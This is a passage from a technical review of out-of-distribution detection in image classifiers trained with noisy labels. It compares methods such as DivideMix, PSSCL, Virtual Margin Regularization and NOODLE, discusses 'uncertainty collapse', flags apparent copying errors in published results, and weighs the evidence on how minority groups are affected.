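| ProMix | 79.3 | 76.1 | 63.9 |
| UNICON | 77.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| PSSCL | 77.0 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| DivideMix | 75.6 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| LongReMix | 75.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| RRL | 74.6 | 47.8 | 56.6 |
| L2B | 58.4 | 68.4 | 60.3 |

RRL is only 2.4 points less accurate than PSSCL, but its near-OOD AUROC is 29.6 points lower and slightly below chance. Without RRL, the near-OOD results would be little evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to OOD detection, because the other five methods with similar accuracy have near-OOD AUROCs within two points of each other. The far-OOD results are stronger evidence, since ProMix has the highest accuracy but a far-OOD AUROC 12 points below UNICON's.

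Accuracy still correlated with AUROC across the benchmark, at about 0.71. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with real labelling errors, RRL had both the highest accuracy (85.0%) and the highest far-OOD AUROC (97.7%). The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.75 across the seven methods tested on Food-101N, but close to zero on Animal-10N, which covers ten kinds of animal and also has real labelling errors. With only seven methods, neither rank correlation is precise.

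Most results come from single runs, and some of the numbers look like copying errors. Five of six methods each have exactly the same AUROC on two different sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, although their accuracies differ between the sets. DivideMix also has identical far-OOD results on CIFAR-10 with 90% uniform noise and with 40% class-conditional noise, although its accuracy is 76.0% with the former and 93.4% with the latter.

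### Uncertainty collapse

Mao and colleagues attribute the poor detection to what they call uncertainty collapse, in which ID images that the network misclassifies with low confidence get the same scores and similar features as OOD inputs. They propose that conflicting labels lead the network to discount class-specific features, so these images move towards the boundaries between classes, where OOD inputs also tend to lie.

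The features give some support to this account. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, the features of misclassified images varied along fewer directions than those of correctly classified ones and lay closer to those of OOD inputs. The best evidence is that, as mentioned earlier, the AUROC between ID errors and OOD inputs fell from about 71% to 50% when DivideMix trained on noisy labels instead of clean ones. The number of errors also fell, so the remaining errors must have become harder to separate from OOD inputs.

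The breakdown by confidence is less informative. Mao and colleagues split the test images at the median MSP and then compared energy scores. MSP and energy scores usually rise and fall together, so errors with low MSP would tend to have OOD-like energy scores anyway. The breakdown for CIFAR-100 at 50% noise also implies an accuracy of only 32%, far below that of any method in the main results.

Uncertainty collapse also can't explain most of the failures on CIFAR-10, where few images are misclassified. With 50% noise on CIFAR-10, RRL had an accuracy of 93.9% and a far-OOD AUROC of 51.1%. By the AUROC identity, the AUROC for correctly classified images was at most 54.4%, even if every misclassified image scored below every OOD input. RRL's scores therefore hardly separated even correctly classified images from OOD inputs. By the same identity, a 21-point drop in the AUROC for misclassified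 images lowers the overall AUROC by less than one point when 4% of images are misclassified, and by about five points when 24% are.

Mixup may explain part of the rest. DivideMix trains on blended images, and its far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise was 69.7%. Choi and colleagues measured a similar AUROC for the energy score after mixup training on clean labels, and kNN did far better in the same setting. Mao and colleagues write that alternative scores, including Mahalanobis, did not outperform energy in representative tests, but their preprint omits the numbers. They leave a full study of distance-based scores to future work.

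### Virtual Margin Regularization

Mao and colleagues also tested a repair, Virtual Margin Regularization (VMR). It takes the images whose labels the noisy-label method trusts and creates artificial feature vectors in sparse regions around the classes or between them. An added loss term then pushes the energies of these virtual outliers away from those of the trusted images:

$$L = L_{\text{host}} + \lambda_{\text{VOS}}\, L_{\text{VOS}}$$

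Here $L_{\text{host}}$ is the loss of the original method, and VOS is the earlier outlier-synthesis method that supplies the second term. Detection still uses the ordinary energy score. The table shows the results, in per cent, of adding VMR to PSSCL on CIFAR-10.

| Label noise | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Far-OOD AUROC, before | Far-OOD AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 96.4 | 97.2 | 93.4 | 95.8 |
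| 50% uniform | 95.6 | 96.3 | 92.3 | 95.9 |
| 80% uniform | 93.7 | 95.9 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
| 40% class-conditional | 93.9 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 |

VMR improved both measures in all four settings. One reported gain on the human labels for CIFAR-10 was 13.6 points, but the baseline for that gain is one of the duplicated figures. Mao and colleagues demonstrate VMR mainly with PSSCL, which was already one of the better detectors. They note that far-OOD detection improved more consistently than near-OOD detection.

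Better separation of ID errors from OOD inputs can't account for all of VMR's gain. Suppose the AUROC for ID errors against OOD inputs was 50% before VMR in the class-conditional row. Raising it to 100% would have brought the overall AUROC to only 90.5% if detection had not also improved for correctly classified images. VMR appears to improve the energy score generally, and might do so with clean labels as well.

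VMR could hurt performance on minority groups. Waterbirds on land are rare, so they lie in a sparse region of the waterbird class, where VMR places its outliers. Sample selection may also have removed many of them from the trusted images. The network could then learn to treat these birds as unfamiliar, but no published study has tested whether it does.

### NOODLE: cleaning the features

Al Azad and Ibrahim designed NOODLE (Noise-robust Out-Of-Distribution Learning) for detection when training labels are noisy. Because distance-based detectors depend on the features, NOODLE combines a corrected loss with a penalty on the features.

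For each batch of training images, NOODLE puts the feature vectors side by side in a matrix $H$. It then finds the K directions that capture most of the batch's features, where K is usually the number of classes. If the columns of $Q$ are these directions, $H$ splits into two parts:

$$H = QQ^\top H + R$$

The first part has low rank, meaning that it uses only K directions. The second, $R$, is the remainder for each image. The training loss is

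$$L = L_{\text{corrected}} + \lambda \sum_{n} \lVert R_n \rVert$$

where $R_n$ is the remainder for image $n$. Penalising the length, rather than its square, pushes most remainders towards zero but tolerates a few large ones. When a network memorises a wrong label, it may use a direction that few other images need, and the penalty should discourage this. At test time, NOODLE measures the kNN or Mahalanobis distance from the input's features to the low-rank parts of the training features.

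Al Azad and Ibrahim trained DenseNet-101 networks from scratch and tested them on six OOD datasets. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent, so lower is better. The first four result columns are for CIFAR-10 with clean labels or uniform noise, and the last two are for human labels, 40% of which are wrong. CM and VolMinNet both learn a transition matrix during training. All rows use the kNN score except NOODLE, which uses whichever version did best.

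| Training | Clean | 10% | 30% | 50% | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-100, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.1 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 49.7 | 32.5 | 43.2 |
| DivideMix | 40.8 | 56.2 | 38.2 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 56.3 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 18.6 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 68.5 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 19.7 | 20.7 | 39.0 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 46.1 |
| CM | 18.3 | 18.5 | 23.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 | 49.5 |
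| VolMinNet | 15.0 | 16.6 | 27.8 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 56.7 |
| NOODLE | 14.4 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 27.3 | 27.9 | 36.5 |

### Is loss correction enough on its own?

With uniform noise, loss correction provides most of the benefit. At 50% noise, CM lowers FPR95 by 18 points, and NOODLE lowers it by four more. At the two lower noise rates, CM alone achieves about three quarters of NOODLE's improvement. These results contradict Al Azad and Ibrahim's claim that existing noisy-label methods are largely ineffective for OOD detection.

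On both label sets with 40% human errors, however, CM and VolMinNet did worse than no correction. One reason may be that human errors depend on the individual picture, which a transition matrix can't represent. For CIFAR-100, the matrix also has 10,000 entries to estimate. But CM improved detection on four less noisy sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, and on Animal-10N it lowered FPR95 from 70.4% to 33.5%.

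In the ablations, adding the low-rank penalty improved detection with both CM and symmetric cross-entropy, and with both distance scores. CM with kNN generally worked best on CIFAR-10, while symmetric cross-entropy with Mahalanobis worked best on CIFAR-100.

The penalty's benefit may depend little on whether labels are wrong. NOODLE's FPR95 was 3.9 points lower than CM's with clean labels and 4.0 points lower at 50% uniform noise. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Al Azad, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2025) tested a related penalty using only correctly labelled data. This penalty keeps "pseudo-labels", which are extra predictions that the network generates for itself, in a low-dimensional subspace. It lowered FPR95 from 17.0% to 14.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.7% to 33.6% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that such penalties also help when no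 labels are wrong.

NOODLE's lead over the alternatives is also uncertain. The paper reports whichever version of NOODLE did best in each test, and it doesn't report variation between runs. For the noisiest human labels on CIFAR-10, the main results give symmetric cross-entropy an FPR95 of 34.5%, but the supplement gives 25.6%, which matches the average of its individual results and would beat NOODLE.

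The comparison is especially unfair to DivideMix. It reached only 81.2% accuracy in these tests with clean CIFAR-10 labels, whereas Mao and colleagues reached 96.1% with 20% noise. Poor training could explain its weak detection, so the table provides little evidence about sample selection.

NOODLE's penalty could also fall mainly on minority groups. The earlier SPROD example has three features at r = 0.9: the kind of bird (1 or −1), the background (1.5 or −1.5), and a feature that is 2 for any bird. With two classes, NOODLE keeps two directions. One is the third feature, and the other combines the background, weighted 0.85, with the kind of bird, weighted 0.52. The remainder has a length of 0.08 for a waterbird on water and 1.63 for a waterbird on land, so the penalty would push the network to remove the information that distinguishes minority birds from majority ones.

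### Evidence on minority groups

The closest existing test measured calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class task and inverted some of the images so that the minority group made up 30% of the data. They trained networks with DivideMix, with a robust loss and with a method that estimates transition probabilities for individual images. Calibration for the majority group was robust to noise rates below 25%, but calibration for the minority group was sensitive even to low noise rates. Calibration can change without affecting the order of the scores, so these results don't show that detection became worse.

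Sample selection has known problems with rare classes, which are easier to study than rare combinations of class and background. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) examined a method that keeps low-loss examples, using skin images with 20% instance-dependent label noise. In two rare classes, the correctly labelled images had higher losses than most mislabelled images in the dataset. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) found that the imbalance between classes grows during training, because a network that sees fewer examples of a rare class becomes worse at recognising its correctly labelled examples.

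A small, correctly labelled validation set can help. Jo and colleagues added uniform label noise to the whole Waterbirds training set. At 30% noise, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% for GroupDRO and from 91.0% to 68.9% for the nearest-neighbour label correction described earlier. For their method, which compares training images with the validation set, it fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%.

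The gap was much larger when all the errors were in the minority groups. As the noise rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, worst-group accuracy with the neighbour vote fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, although only about 3% of all training labels were wrong at the 60% rate. The method with the validation set still reached 78.3% at that rate.

The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* gave almost all mislabelled minority images a weight close to zero. Neither paper measured OOD detection. Their weights could be combined with a kNN score on the retrained features, but they would not change a kNN score on frozen features.
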